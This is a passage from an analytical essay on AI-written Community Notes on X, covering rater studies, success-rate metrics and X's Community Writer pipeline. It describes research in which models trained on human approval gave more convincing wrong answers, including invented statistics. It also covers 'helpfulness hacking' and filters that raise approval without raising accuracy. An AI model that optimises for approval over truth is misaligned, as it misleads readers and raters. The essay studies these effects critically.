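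ChatGPT 3.5 was a poor fact-checker. It correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones, and gave "unsure" verdicts on most of the others. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyzed the data, put its accuracy at 52% when "unsure" counts as wrong. The experiment therefore shows that readers adopted some of a poor fact-checker's mistakes, but it provides little evidence about the effects of a good one.

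This problem persists with newer, better models. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans discussed headlines with web-searching chatbots built on GPT 5.1. The researchers gave one chatbot a left-leaning persona and left-leaning news sources, and gave the other a right-leaning persona and sources. Participants rated their trust in each headline before and after the conversation.

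This time the fact-checks raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones, even when the bot's politics differed from the participant's. A politically distant bot was less effective only at raising trust in true headlines that were also politically distant from the participant. But trust also shifted significantly when the bot was wrong or gave an inconclusive answer.

He and colleagues used conversations and a five-point trust scale, while DeVerna and colleagues used fixed text and a yes-or-no question, so the size of the improvement isn't directly comparable. In both studies, though, readers' beliefs moved toward the AI's verdict when that verdict was wrong. The finding about political distance is also a problem for bridging, because if people will accept a mistaken correction from a bot with opposing politics, agreement across the political divide offers less protection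 against that mistake.

People may also get worse at judging for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people who judged real and fake news items over a month. With an AI's help, their accuracy improved by 21% on average, but by week four their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. The study was small, and each unaided test used only four new items, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The gain was also measured under favorable conditions, because the researchers had tested the AI on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong.

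### Text written to win approval

Nobody had tuned the articles in the crowd experiments to score well with raters, though publishers of false news do try to be believed, which may partly explain why Godel's crowds struggled. An AI writer can be tuned this way, and X already trains models on past ratings. Two experiments suggest how such tuning can affect accuracy.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had almost 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. They then used another model to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its ratings correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.84 in a validation sample.

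The instruction to provide facts and evidence made the models most persuasive but also less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. Using a reward model to pick the replies most likely to persuade raised the persuasiveness of open models by 2.3 percentage points and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

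The evidence suggests that falsehoods do not persuade better than facts. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims had no positive association with persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Models persuaded people by giving them more information, and the extra information was less reliable.

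That mechanism should be weaker in Community Notes, because a 280-character note has room for perhaps two or three checkable claims, while GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation when told to use information. An AI writer could still gain approval by adding a precise number that it hasn't properly checked.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether people's approval tracks accuracy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chatbots. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings.

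The researchers applied this kind of training to small models that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. Human evaluators then judged whether each output was correct, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after training. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. The reading task used two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on judgments of answers to this type of question. In the programming task, models were rewarded for passing two easy tests, which stood in for the checks people tend to run.

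| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more likely to be correct, but their wrong answers were more convincing, with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. In one case, a trained model made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Evaluators didn't put in less effort after the training. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after it, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

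When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the choice of reward, rather than training itself, was the cause. But the models were small even for 2024, and a reward for passing two easy tests strongly encourages programs that pass only those tests. The experiment shows that training on approval can have this effect, but not how large the effect would be in a current system that searches the web.

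A change of this size would have a large effect on a majority vote. Suppose 11 people vote independently on a wrong answer, and each has a 41% chance of accepting it, as in the second row before training. The majority will accept it about 27% of the time. Raising each person's chance to 65.1% increases that to about 85%.

These percentages show why we can't assume the results from news articles carry over. They don't predict how Community Notes would perform, because real wrong answers vary in how convincing they are and X's crowd includes some people who know the subject. Allen's and Resnick's crowds did well because their members, on average, leaned toward the truth. A crowd rating notes from a writer tuned to please it may not lean that way, even though its approval rate would rise.

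## How AI-written notes score with raters

On X, raters like AI-written notes slightly better than human-written ones. Whether X also shows AI notes to the public more often is less clear. In Li and Bakker's field study, X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. The R Street Institute analyzed seven months of data on all AI writers and found the reverse, 18.0% for AI notes and 8.9% for human ones. Both pairs of figures are correct. They differ mainly because the notes were on different posts and different numbers of people had a chance to rate them.

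### One AI writer against people on the same posts

Over three months, Li and Bakker's system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The study covers 108,169 ratings that 42,521 contributors gave these notes. Li and Bakker left out other AI writers' notes because they could document only how their own system worked.

The comparison covers 1,597 posts, but people had written notes on only 814 of them, so the other 783 had only an AI note. (The main results were similar when Li and Bakker used only the 814.) The AI writer also determined which posts entered the study. It skipped 29.0% of the posts it retrieved because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and another 6.9% because it found too little evidence. A human-written note later reached helpful status on 12.2% of the posts skipped for lack of evidence. The comparison excludes those notes because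 it covers only posts where the AI writer had something to cite.

Raters of every leaning preferred the AI notes on average. Li and Bakker sorted raters into three groups by rater factor and calculated the share of each group's ratings on each note that were "helpful". Among neutral raters, this share averaged 89.6% for AI notes and 76.8% for human notes. The averages were 79.6% and 68.1% among left-leaning raters, and 73.1% and 67.5% among right-leaning raters.

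Li and Bakker also fitted a model to the individual ratings, allowing for the fact that some raters are more generous and some notes more popular. With "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, their estimates put the advantage of an AI note at:

0.104 − 0.087 × rater factor − 0.190 × (rater factor)²

For a centrist, whose factor is 0, the AI notes' advantage is about ten percentage points. It is also ten points for a left-leaning rater at −0.5, but only about one point for a right-leaning rater at +0.5. Beyond roughly +0.55 the advantage is negative, so strongly right-leaning raters would prefer the human notes. That crossing point is approximate because the model assumes the advantage follows a smooth curve.

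An advantage this uneven is worth less under bridging than under a simple vote, because the algorithm puts part of it down to viewpoint.

The advantage also varied with the comparison and the subject. When the statistical model allowed for differences between posts instead of between notes, the ten-point advantage among centrists fell to 6.6 points. The advantage was largest on health and medicine, at 17 points, and close to zero on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker's explanation is that health claims usually have an authoritative source to cite, while spotting a fake image takes specialized tools that their system lacked.

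### Why better-liked notes reached fewer readers

AI writers had to wait for users' requests, while people could write a note at any time. In *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes* (2026), Gong and Siqi Wu report that AI writers responded within minutes, so most of the delay in AI notes probably came from waiting for requests. By the time an AI note appeared, a human note had often been collecting ratings for hours. In Li and Bakker's data, the median human note got 51 ratings and the median AI note got 22.

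Having few ratings keeps a note's score low, and a note with fewer than about ten has almost no chance of reaching helpful status. In this study, 30% of the AI notes and 14% of the human notes had fewer than ten ratings, and X showed none of these notes.

Li and Bakker tested this explanation by comparing notes with similar exposure.

| Notes compared | AI notes with helpful status | Human notes with helpful status |
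|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% of 1,614 | 18.0% of 1,332 |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% of 1,127 | 20.9% of 1,146 |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% of 680 | 27.0% of 858 |
| At least 50 ratings | 29.4% of 466 | 28.8% of 676 |
| Written within an hour of each other | 21.6% of 190 | 22.8% of 215 |

The human lead shrinks at ten ratings and disappears at thirty. This comparison is imperfect because a note probably attracts more ratings once X shows it to everyone, so a high count can be a result of helpful status as well as a cause. Matching notes by time avoids that problem. AI and human notes that appeared on the same post within an hour of each other got about the same number of ratings (medians of 54 and 57) and reached helpful status about equally often. However, only 12% of the AI notes had a human note that close in time.

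These checks explain why the AI notes scored lower than the human notes, but they don't show the AI notes scoring higher. The best evidence that they do comes from an analysis of 1,674 notes on 663 posts, limited to people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes' average helpfulness score was 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the human notes. The estimated difference within posts was 0.019, which is statistically significant but much smaller than the score of 0.4 a note needs to be shown. These raters were similar to X's raters as a whole in political leaning and generosity, so the result probably isn't due to an unusual group of raters.

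Individual raters see little difference between AI and human notes. In another analysis, Li and Bakker found 21,978 cases in which one person had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The person gave both notes the same rating in 71.0% of these cases, preferred the AI note in 15.8% and preferred the human note in 13.2%.

The AI notes' lead can disappear when each post counts equally. Li and Bakker compared X's own scores for 1,020 pairs of an AI note and a human note on the same post. The AI note scored higher in 52.3% of the pairs, which could be chance. But a post with one AI note and five human notes supplies five pairs, including some easy wins over weak human notes. When every post had the same weight, the AI note won 46.4% of the time. X's scores still include the penalty for arriving late, so this figure probably understates how much raters liked the AI notes. Overall,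 this AI writer's notes were about as popular as the human notes on the same posts, and perhaps slightly more popular.

### Success rates with different denominators

R Street examined 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts and 392,451 notes by people, written from September 2025 to March 2026. It argued that the share of all notes with helpful status is a poor measure of quality, because most notes never get a verdict and the measure counts them as failures. It proposed a "verdict success rate" instead, which is the number of notes with helpful status divided by the number with either verdict, helpful or not helpful.

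The same calculation works for Li and Bakker's notes.

| | AI notes (R Street) | Human notes (R Street) | AI notes (Li and Bakker) | Human notes (Li and Bakker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 | 1,614 | 1,332 |
| Helpful status | 5,673 | 35,118 | 211 | 240 |
| Not-helpful status | 718 | 16,130 | 18 | 55 |
| Share of all notes with a verdict | 20.3% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 22.1% |
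| Share of all notes with helpful status | 18.0% | 8.9% | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Share of decided notes with helpful status | 88.8% | 68.5% | 92.1% | 81.4% |

In R Street's data, AI notes are rated helpful 2.0 times as often as human notes when all notes count, but 1.3 times as often when only notes that received a verdict count. More than half of the doubling therefore comes from AI notes getting a verdict more often, and the rest from a larger share of those verdicts being "helpful." In Li and Bakker's data, people have the higher helpful rate among all notes, but the AI writer has the higher rate among notes that received a verdict.

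The human rate among all notes is also twice as high in Li and Bakker's study as in R Street's, most likely because the studies cover different posts. Li and Bakker's posts had all drawn requests for a note, while people write notes on all kinds of posts, including cryptocurrency spam that few contributors will ever rate. R Street includes human notes on all these posts in its comparison with AI notes, so its figures reflect differences between posts as well as between writers.

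About 17.6% of R Street's human notes said that the post was not misleading, and some of these could not have succeeded because X has a rule against showing such notes. If the rule applied throughout the period R Street studied, the success rate among human notes that X could have shown was about 10.9%, compared with 8.9% among all human notes.

Counting only decided notes also inflates the success rate of writers that delete weak notes early, as X's own AI writer does. If AI writers had deleted another 718 notes that were heading for rejection, counting them would lower the AI success rate among decided notes from 88.8% to 79.8%. The rate among all notes would fall only from 18.0% to 17.6%.

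A second problem is that notes with a verdict are not a random sample. R Street identified 7,040 undecided AI notes that it considered short of ratings. Applying each writer's verdict success rate to them, R Street projected that enough ratings would put 6,193 more notes in front of the public. This assumes that nearly every note with enough ratings gets a verdict. Li and Bakker's data suggest otherwise. Among their AI notes with at least 50 ratings, 29.4% had helpful status, fewer than 1% had not-helpful status and about 70% were still undecided. At that rate, the 7,040 notes would yield roughly 2,100 more published ones, about a third of the projection. (R Street had set aside notes already held back for one-sided support, but a note with few ratings may run into the same obstacle later.)

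A raw count of helpful notes is an even worse measure because it ignores how many notes the account wrote. In *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025), Mantzarlis reports that an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had the most notes with helpful status on X since September 1, with 174. It had written 1,143 notes, more than twice as many as anyone else, so only about 15% of its notes had reached that status.

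X's vice president of product, Keith Coleman, made a similar inference from volume in Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. He said that "people clearly value notes from AI writers" and cited the growing number appearing on X. But that number can grow just because AI writers submit more notes. From October 2025 to February 2026, their monthly output rose from 1,656 notes to 8,109, while the share with helpful status stayed between 17.5% and 20.2%. The growth therefore doesn't show that raters valued AI notes more, though they evidently valued many of them.

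How well AI writers compare with humans also depends on which humans they are compared with. Gong and Wu audited 20 AI writers from September 2025 to May 2026 and found that a larger share of their notes were rated helpful than of lay contributors' notes, but a smaller share than of expert writers' notes. Li and Bakker's AI writer had a success rate of 13.1%, which was higher than that of 84.7% of individual human writers but below the human average of 18.0% on the same posts. Both results are possible because most human writers rarely get a note shown.

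### The reasons raters gave

The reasons raters gave help explain what they liked about AI notes. Li and Bakker compared the reason tags for AI and human notes on the same posts, while R Street pooled all the ratings in its data.

| Tag | AI (Li and Bakker) | Human (Li and Bakker) | AI (R Street) | Human (R Street) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Favorable tags** | | | | |
| Cites good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% | 59.2% | 53.6% |
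| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 47.6% |
| **Unfavorable tags** | | | | |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% | 21.2% | 33.3% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% | 39.2% |
| Sources missing or unreliable | 21.8% | 26.5% | 25.3% | 25.5% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% | 50.6% | 42.4% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% | 31.9% | 31.6% |

In both studies, raters gave AI notes more credit for sources and neutral language, and complained less about bias and opinion. But they complained more often that AI notes were unnecessary. Li and Bakker traced these complaints to their system taking posts too literally and correcting jokes, satire or personal opinions, even though they had designed it to look at how other users had responded to a post.

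Every AI note in R Street's data had a link, but 12.2% of human notes had none. Yet raters who disliked a note tagged it for missing or unreliable sources equally often whether an AI or a human wrote it. Either raters were more suspicious of the AI writers' links, or the tag doesn't very precisely record what is in the note.

Raters chose "incorrect" about equally often for AI and human notes, but this does not show that the two kinds of notes were equally accurate. X offers the unfavorable tags, including "incorrect", only to people who rate a note "not helpful" or "somewhat helpful". Raters who believe a false note and rate it "helpful" therefore cannot tag it as incorrect.

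Suppose 100 people rate the false note about three library closures in Alder County. Ninety believe it and rate it helpful. Three of the other ten have looked up the annual report and choose "incorrect". Another 100 people rate the true note about two closures, and 40 of them reject it because they dislike the county government. Twelve of these 40 choose "incorrect" without checking anything. "Incorrect" appears in 30% of the unfavorable ratings for each note. Among all raters, 12% choose it for the true note and 3% for the false one, so the true note looks worse.

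Even if raters always applied the "incorrect" tag honestly, its percentages could be equal for writers with different error rates, because they count only "not helpful" ratings. R Street's figures allow a rough correction. "Not helpful" ratings made up 31.8% of all ratings for AI notes and 35.3% for human notes, so the "incorrect" tag appeared on about 10.1% of all ratings for AI notes and 11.2% for human notes. This difference could mean that AI notes contain slightly fewer errors or that their errors are slightly more convincing.

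There could also be a real difference even though Li and Bakker found no significant one. They estimate that "incorrect" was 1.4 percentage points more common on AI notes, with a margin of error from about 1.4 points less common to 4.2 points more common.

A note is still worth checking if many people who would normally like it tag it "incorrect", but one with few such tags isn't necessarily accurate.

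The wording of the notes doesn't explain much of the AI advantage either. Li and Bakker's AI notes averaged 36 words, against 27 for the human notes, and were harder to read and cited more links. Controlling for these features, tone and toxicity reduced the advantage among centrists only from 10.4 points to 8.8. Greater accuracy could explain some of the remaining advantage, but so could a more confident style or a better choice of facts, neither of which the model included.

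### Notes revised at raters' suggestion

Collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and revises, let researchers see what happens when raters explain how to improve a note. De and colleagues analyzed all 19,146 versions written up to May 5, 2026, and 211,850 ratings and suggestions. They used GPT-5.5 to sort the written suggestions by purpose and Grok to judge whether the next version adopted them.

About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim. Another 21% were about whether the post needed a note or about other Community Notes policies, and 16% asked for more context. Only 7% criticized the sources. Nearly half of all suggestions contained neither a link nor a checkable claim.

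Grok was most likely to adopt criticisms of sources (37.7%) and editorial changes (31.3%). It adopted 1.2% of suggestions based on personal values. Some raters objected to AI writing notes at all, and few of those comments changed the text.

Notes tended to score higher after revision. De and colleagues looked at 285 revisions that had adopted at least one suggestion and had scores before and after, to find out which changes helped. Three kinds of suggestion were each associated with a significantly larger gain, by about 0.08 to 0.09: challenges to a claim, comments on policy, and editorial changes. Suggestions from very active raters were also associated with larger gains, and those from politically extreme raters with smaller ones.

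Criticism of sources had no significant effect on the score, although Grok adopted this kind of criticism most often. Whether a suggestion included a link or was otherwise verifiable made no significant difference either. With so few revisions, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. Still, the results are consistent with many raters judging a note by its text without opening the link, in which case a better source would improve the note's grounding but not its score.

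Part of the rise in scores after revision may not reflect better notes. Grok is more likely to replace a draft that has scored badly, and some drafts score badly only because they happened to get harsh raters. The next version of such a draft would tend to score higher even if Grok had changed nothing. De and colleagues found that low-scoring drafts improved the most, though these also had more real faults to fix. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, so a change in score can also reflect different raters.

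Despite the revisions, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. X treats each revision as a new note, so the 1.8% may understate the share of posts that received a helpful collaborative note. If it covers all 19,146 versions, about 345 versions reached helpful status, on at most 3.3% of the 10,600 posts, which is still far below the other two rates.

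The shortage of raters accounts for much of this. The median collaborative note had just five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. At least half of collaborative notes therefore had fewer than the ten or so ratings that Miller and colleagues give as the practical minimum for helpful status. Each new version also starts with no ratings, so revising a note can lose ratings it needed. De and colleagues suggest carrying some earlier ratings forward, using people who rated both versions to estimate how the other raters would have reacted to the change.

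Agreement was also harder to reach among the raters who did take part, because they were more politically polarized than other raters. They were also far more active, with an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for other raters. The posts may have differed too. Of the posts with a collaborative note, 76.5% had no other note, which could mean that they were harder to fact-check or just that fewer people had noticed them.

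### Real raters, but no answer key

Field ratings have an important advantage over laboratory studies because X's raters judge real notes for their own reasons, while paid participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. R Street's data include more than 33 million of these field ratings. Together, these studies show that AI writers can regularly win approval from people with different politics, on many subjects and in large numbers, even though the rating form labels the notes as AI-written.

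None of the studies measured whether the notes were true, so their results would not reveal errors that raters missed. Li and Bakker recorded ratings, scores and tags, Gong and Wu compared how often notes were rated helpful, and De and colleagues compared how scores changed. R Street measured quality by verdicts. It also read some rejected AI notes and describes them as often accurate but unnecessary, though these were examples rather than a systematic check.

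A case from October 2025 shows how little a false note can affect these statistics. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed AI-written note that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of large crowds at a Boston protest to 2017. The note never reached helpful status, so the rating system kept it off the public post. But contributors could see it, and screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a since-deleted post, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. If the note stayed undecided, as most notes do, it is not counted in the AI writers' 88.8% success rate, which covers only decided notes.

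## AI writers built to earn helpful ratings

X uses contributors' ratings both to decide which notes to show and to guide its own AI writer, the Community Writer. The Community Writer uses past ratings to choose posts, write notes and filter drafts, and it deletes notes whose early ratings are poor. Its success with raters therefore partly reflects how well X can predict their ratings.

### Predicted approval as a reward

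Li and colleagues proposed training AI writers to earn helpful ratings in 2025, before X had admitted any. They called the method reinforcement learning from community feedback, after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots on people's ratings. A developer would train a reward model to predict how different kinds of contributors would rate a new note. The developer would then calculate the helpfulness score that the predicted ratings would produce, and adjust the writing model so that its notes scored higher.

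Predicting each group's ratings separately keeps the writing model from pleasing only one side. In the earlier example with two political camps, a note with predicted ratings of 0.9 from both would earn a reward of 0.6, while one with 0.95 and 0.15 would earn 0.25. But the false note about three library closures would also earn 0.6 if the reward model correctly predicted that both camps would believe it. The county's annual report affects the reward only if raters are likely to look it up.

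Li and colleagues called this risk "helpfulness hacking" and thought it could grow as models improve, because a stronger model could assemble solid-looking evidence for nearly any claim. Wen and colleagues had already seen something similar in small models, which gave more convincing wrong answers after being trained on approval.

Li and colleagues also worried that AI notes would all end up in the same bland, inoffensive style, and suggested rewarding models for trying new styles and framings. That might make the notes less dull, but not necessarily more accurate. They also suggested training models to verify sources automatically as they write, which would do more for accuracy.

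### Inside the Community Writer

Three of the people behind that proposal, Brad Miller, Keith Coleman and Jay Baxter, are also among the X staff who described the Community Writer in 2026. According to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer uses the same public interface as every other AI writer. X froze the writer's code, models and feeds from June 2 to June 29, 2026, so that the published results would describe one fixed system.

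The process starts with the Notable Post Model, which predicts whether a post will get a helpful note from anyone. It uses the post's content, its views and replies, the author's followers and history of notes, and whether the author is a known parody account. In the largest feed, it passed only 17.1% of posts and dropped about a quarter of those that had a helpful note by a human. If notes about disputed elections usually split raters, the model will probably give posts about them a low score, even if the posts badly need correcting.

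Two models then research the remaining posts: Grok 4.20, a general-purpose model with detailed instructions, and CN Grok, which X trained further on Community Notes data, including what people had found helpful before. Miller and colleagues don't give the exact reward, so it is unclear how closely the training follows the 2025 proposal, but the goal is the same. Both models can search the web and X, open pages, and view images and video. Either can decline to write a note if the post isn't misleading or good sources are missing.

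Each model can produce up to three drafts of a note. ClaimOpinion, a small text classifier that X trained to predict raters' tags and a note's eventual status, picks the highest-scoring draft from each model. If the three drafts are random draws, the chosen one will on average score higher than 75% of the drafts the model might have written for that post. Selecting drafts this way raises predicted approval without any further research.

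The drafts then go through several filters, which X calls rejectors. The Helpfulness Rejector, another customized Grok model, predicts whether the note will reach helpful status. It is more lenient when more readers have asked for a note. The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with 100 recent helpful notes and 100 notes that either raters rejected or the Community Writer deleted, and stops drafts that repeat a specific mistake. The Screenshot Rejector compares images and video in the post with the cited pages.

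Raters never see most of the Community Writer's drafts. The figures for all feeds and second attempts add up to about 240,000 posts with drafted notes and about 40,000 with submitted notes, or one in six. A post counts again each time the writer returns to it. About 3,600 of the 40,000, or 9%, got a helpful note from the writer.

Once a note is up for rating, the Deletion Model checks for new ratings every 60 seconds. It uses the number of ratings and tags from left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters to predict whether the note will reach helpful status. If the prediction is poor enough, it can delete the note after three ratings, and a lower threshold for deletion applies from the fifth rating onward. The Community Writer may also submit a revised note one hour and three hours after the original if the original has not yet reached helpful status.

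This system produced 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. In the fall of 2025, eight AI accounts wrote only 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Of the ratings on the Community Writer's notes, 29% went to notes that reached helpful status, compared with 17% of the ratings on top writers' notes. X has built a system that is good at winning approval with little of its volunteers' time, but none of these figures measures the accuracy of the notes.

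### Admission, hit rates and quotas

Outside developers also have to produce notes that raters will like, or at least that X predicts they will like. Besides the admission thresholds of 95% for working links and 98% for the abuse filter, an account's 50 latest notes must pass ClaimOpinion, which is meant to favor notes that address the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of those notes must score above the 20th percentile of existing helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. This is a low bar, since an account whose scores were distributed like those of existing helpful notes would have 80% above the first cutoff and only 5% below the second. Of 65 accounts that began the process, only five failed this check, though 28 others dropped out before publishing anything. According to X's developer documentation, developers can also have a draft evaluated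 before they submit it, so they can discard low-scoring drafts.

After admission, the number of notes an account may submit each day depends mainly on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − not-helpful notes) ÷ all notes counted

X calculates this over the last 14 days, leaving out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, and also over the account's last 100 notes. It uses the higher of the two.

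Suppose an AI writer submits 45 notes a day, or 630 in 14 days, and 150 of them get too few ratings to count. Of the other 480, 72 reach helpful status, 12 get not-helpful status and 396 stay undecided. If its last 100 notes did no better, its hit rate is:

(72 − 12) ÷ 480 = 12.5%

For hit rates between 10% and 15%, the daily allowance is 50 notes plus 30 for each percentage point above 10%. With a hit rate of 12.5%, this writer may therefore submit 50 + 30 × 2.5 = 125 notes a day. The allowance reaches its maximum of 500 at a hit rate of 20%.

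Other rules limit sudden changes. The daily allowance can't exceed five times the writer's recent daily average, but a low hit rate alone can't reduce it below five notes. The writer gets five notes a day if three of its last five verdicts are "not helpful", and two a day if eight of its last ten are.

These standards are demanding. Among human-written notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, 10.4% reach helpful status and 9.0% get not-helpful status. The difference is a hit rate of 1.4%, and an AI writer with that rate would normally be limited to the minimum of five notes a day.

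The quota is a sensible way to protect volunteers from too many bad notes, but it also rewards writers for choosing subjects on which raters agree. A false note that both sides like adds as much to a writer's hit rate as a true one. If a true note splits raters, the hit rate falls, because the note adds to the total but not to the hits.

Mahadevan, in *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, describes an AI writer built specifically to address political misinformation and expects it to get a low helpfulness rating. With a hit rate of 3%, a writer like this would usually be limited to nine notes a day and the smallest feed, even if everything it wrote was true.

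### Which checks concern truth or sources

Some of these checks examine the facts or the evidence, but most predict how people will react.

| Check | What it tests | Direct test of truth or sources? |
|---|---|---|
| Link check | Whether the link loads | No, only that a page exists |
| Abuse filter | Harassment and abuse | No |
| ClaimOpinion | Whether the note is likely to please raters | No |
| Notable Post Model | Whether the post is likely to get a helpful note | No |
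| Research by the two Grok models | Whether the post is misleading and sources are available | Yes |
| Helpfulness Rejector | Whether the note is likely to reach helpful status | No, though it can search the web |
| Recent Context Rejector | Whether the draft repeats a recent mistake | Only if raters objected to a similar error |
| Screenshot Rejector | Whether media in the post match the sources | Yes, for posts with images or video |
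| Revision Rejector | Whether a new version improves on the old one | Partly, because better sourcing and corrections count |
| Deletion Model | Whether early ratings predict helpful status | Only if raters notice an error |

The Screenshot Rejector is the clearest test of grounding. It receives a high-resolution screenshot of the post, several frames if there is a video, and full-page screenshots of the sources. If a note claims a photo is old, the cited page must contain exactly the same photo. A check like this could have stopped the AI note that wrongly dated the Boston protest video to 2017.

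A draft that fails the first query gets a second chance, but it must then pass three more queries in a row. Suppose a single query wrongly passes 20% of badly sourced notes and correctly passes 90% of sound ones. If the answers are independent, the second chance raises those rates to 20.6% and 97.3%, so most of the sound notes that failed now pass, along with very few additional bad ones. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because a model that misreads a page once may well misread it again.

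This check wouldn't apply to the text-only post about Alder County's libraries. The only checks on a note that cited the library's opening hours as evidence would be the writing model's own research and filters that predict approval. The Helpfulness Rejector could open the link, but X trained it to predict whether a note reaches helpful status. If raters rarely open links, reading the page will do little to improve that prediction.

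Collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and contributors help revise, go through a more general check. According to De and colleagues, a language model estimates each draft's accuracy, and drafts with low estimates don't go to raters. A published note with helpful status is also easier to replace if it turns out to be inaccurate.

However, Grok has up to ten attempts to produce a draft that passes the filters, so the error rate for a single draft understates how often a wrong note could pass. Suppose the accuracy check wrongly passes 10% of inaccurate drafts, and all ten drafts are wrong because they rest on the same misreading of the post. If the check's errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one bad draft gets through. Retries also give Grok more chances to write a good note, so they aren't necessarily a mistake.

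### When the score is also the target

Before anyone optimizes for ratings, a high helpful rate is some evidence that a writer is accurate, because raters catch some errors. Once the writer uses predicted ratings to choose posts and drafts, its helpful rate can rise even if the notes readers see are no more accurate. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

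Suppose an AI writer produces 1,000 drafts, 900 accurate and 100 inaccurate (all numbers in this example are invented). Raters would approve 80% of the accurate drafts and 30% of the inaccurate ones. The developer adds a filter that perfectly predicts which drafts raters will approve. Later, the developer trains the writer on past approval, which makes its inaccurate drafts more convincing, so that raters would approve 60% of them.

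| | Notes submitted | Notes approved | Share of submissions approved | Accuracy of approved notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 750 | 75% | 96% |
| With the filter | 750 | 750 | 100% | 96% |
| With the filter, after training | 780 | 780 | 100% | 92% |

The filter raises the approval rate from 75% to 100%, but readers see the same 750 notes as before. It saves raters the time they would have spent on the other 250, and the notes waiting for ratings become more accurate on average. Raters' approval then gives no further information about which submitted notes are accurate, because the filter has already removed every note they would have rejected.

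Training doubles the number of inaccurate approved notes that readers see, from 30 to 60, yet the approval rate stays at 100%.

X's filters are far from perfect, since only about 9% of the posts for which the Community Writer submits a note get one from it that is rated helpful. The ratings therefore still contain information that the filters didn't predict. But as the filters improve, a high helpful rate will reveal less about accuracy.

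Optimizing for ratings could also make notes more accurate. If past raters often marked notes down for vague claims or bad arithmetic, a model trained on their ratings should learn to avoid both. Errors that raters miss are more likely to be a problem, because training does not discourage them and might even reinforce them.

A helpful rate of 15% may also mean something different for the Community Writer than for a human volunteer, even if both rates come from the same raters. Human writers can learn from ratings too, and the most successful ones probably do, but a volunteer who writes a few notes a month can't test several drafts against a model of the crowd and submit only the best.

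### What deletion leaves behind

Early deletion changes which notes are left to count or read. It inflates the R Street Institute's verdict success rate because that rate ignores notes without a verdict.

The hit rate is harder to inflate because deleted notes still count in the total, but deleting badly rated notes can still raise it. In the earlier example, if the writer deletes the 12 badly rated notes before they get not-helpful status, it still has 72 helpful notes, but the 12 no longer subtract from them. The hit rate rises from 12.5% to 72 ÷ 480, or 15%, and the daily allowance rises from 125 notes to 200.

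Miller and colleagues design their comparison so that the Community Writer doesn't look better just because it deletes its failures sooner. They count a note as low quality if it gets not-helpful status or if its author deletes it, and they also simulate applying the Deletion Model to every writer's past notes.

They don't let outsiders learn what was wrong with the deleted notes, though. Under the rules in the Birdwatch data guide, written for the Community Notes pilot, X removes a deleted note's text from later public releases. The status history still contains the note's ID, creation time, anonymized author and past statuses. If X still follows these rules, a researcher can count the deleted notes but can't read them unless someone saved a copy before the text was removed.

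This could distort an accuracy check in either direction. If the Deletion Model mainly removes false notes, a sample of the surviving notes will make the AI's drafts look more accurate than they were, or less accurate if it mainly removes true notes on divisive subjects. Readers of published notes care about the accuracy of the surviving notes, but anyone assessing how reliably the AI checks facts also needs the deleted ones.

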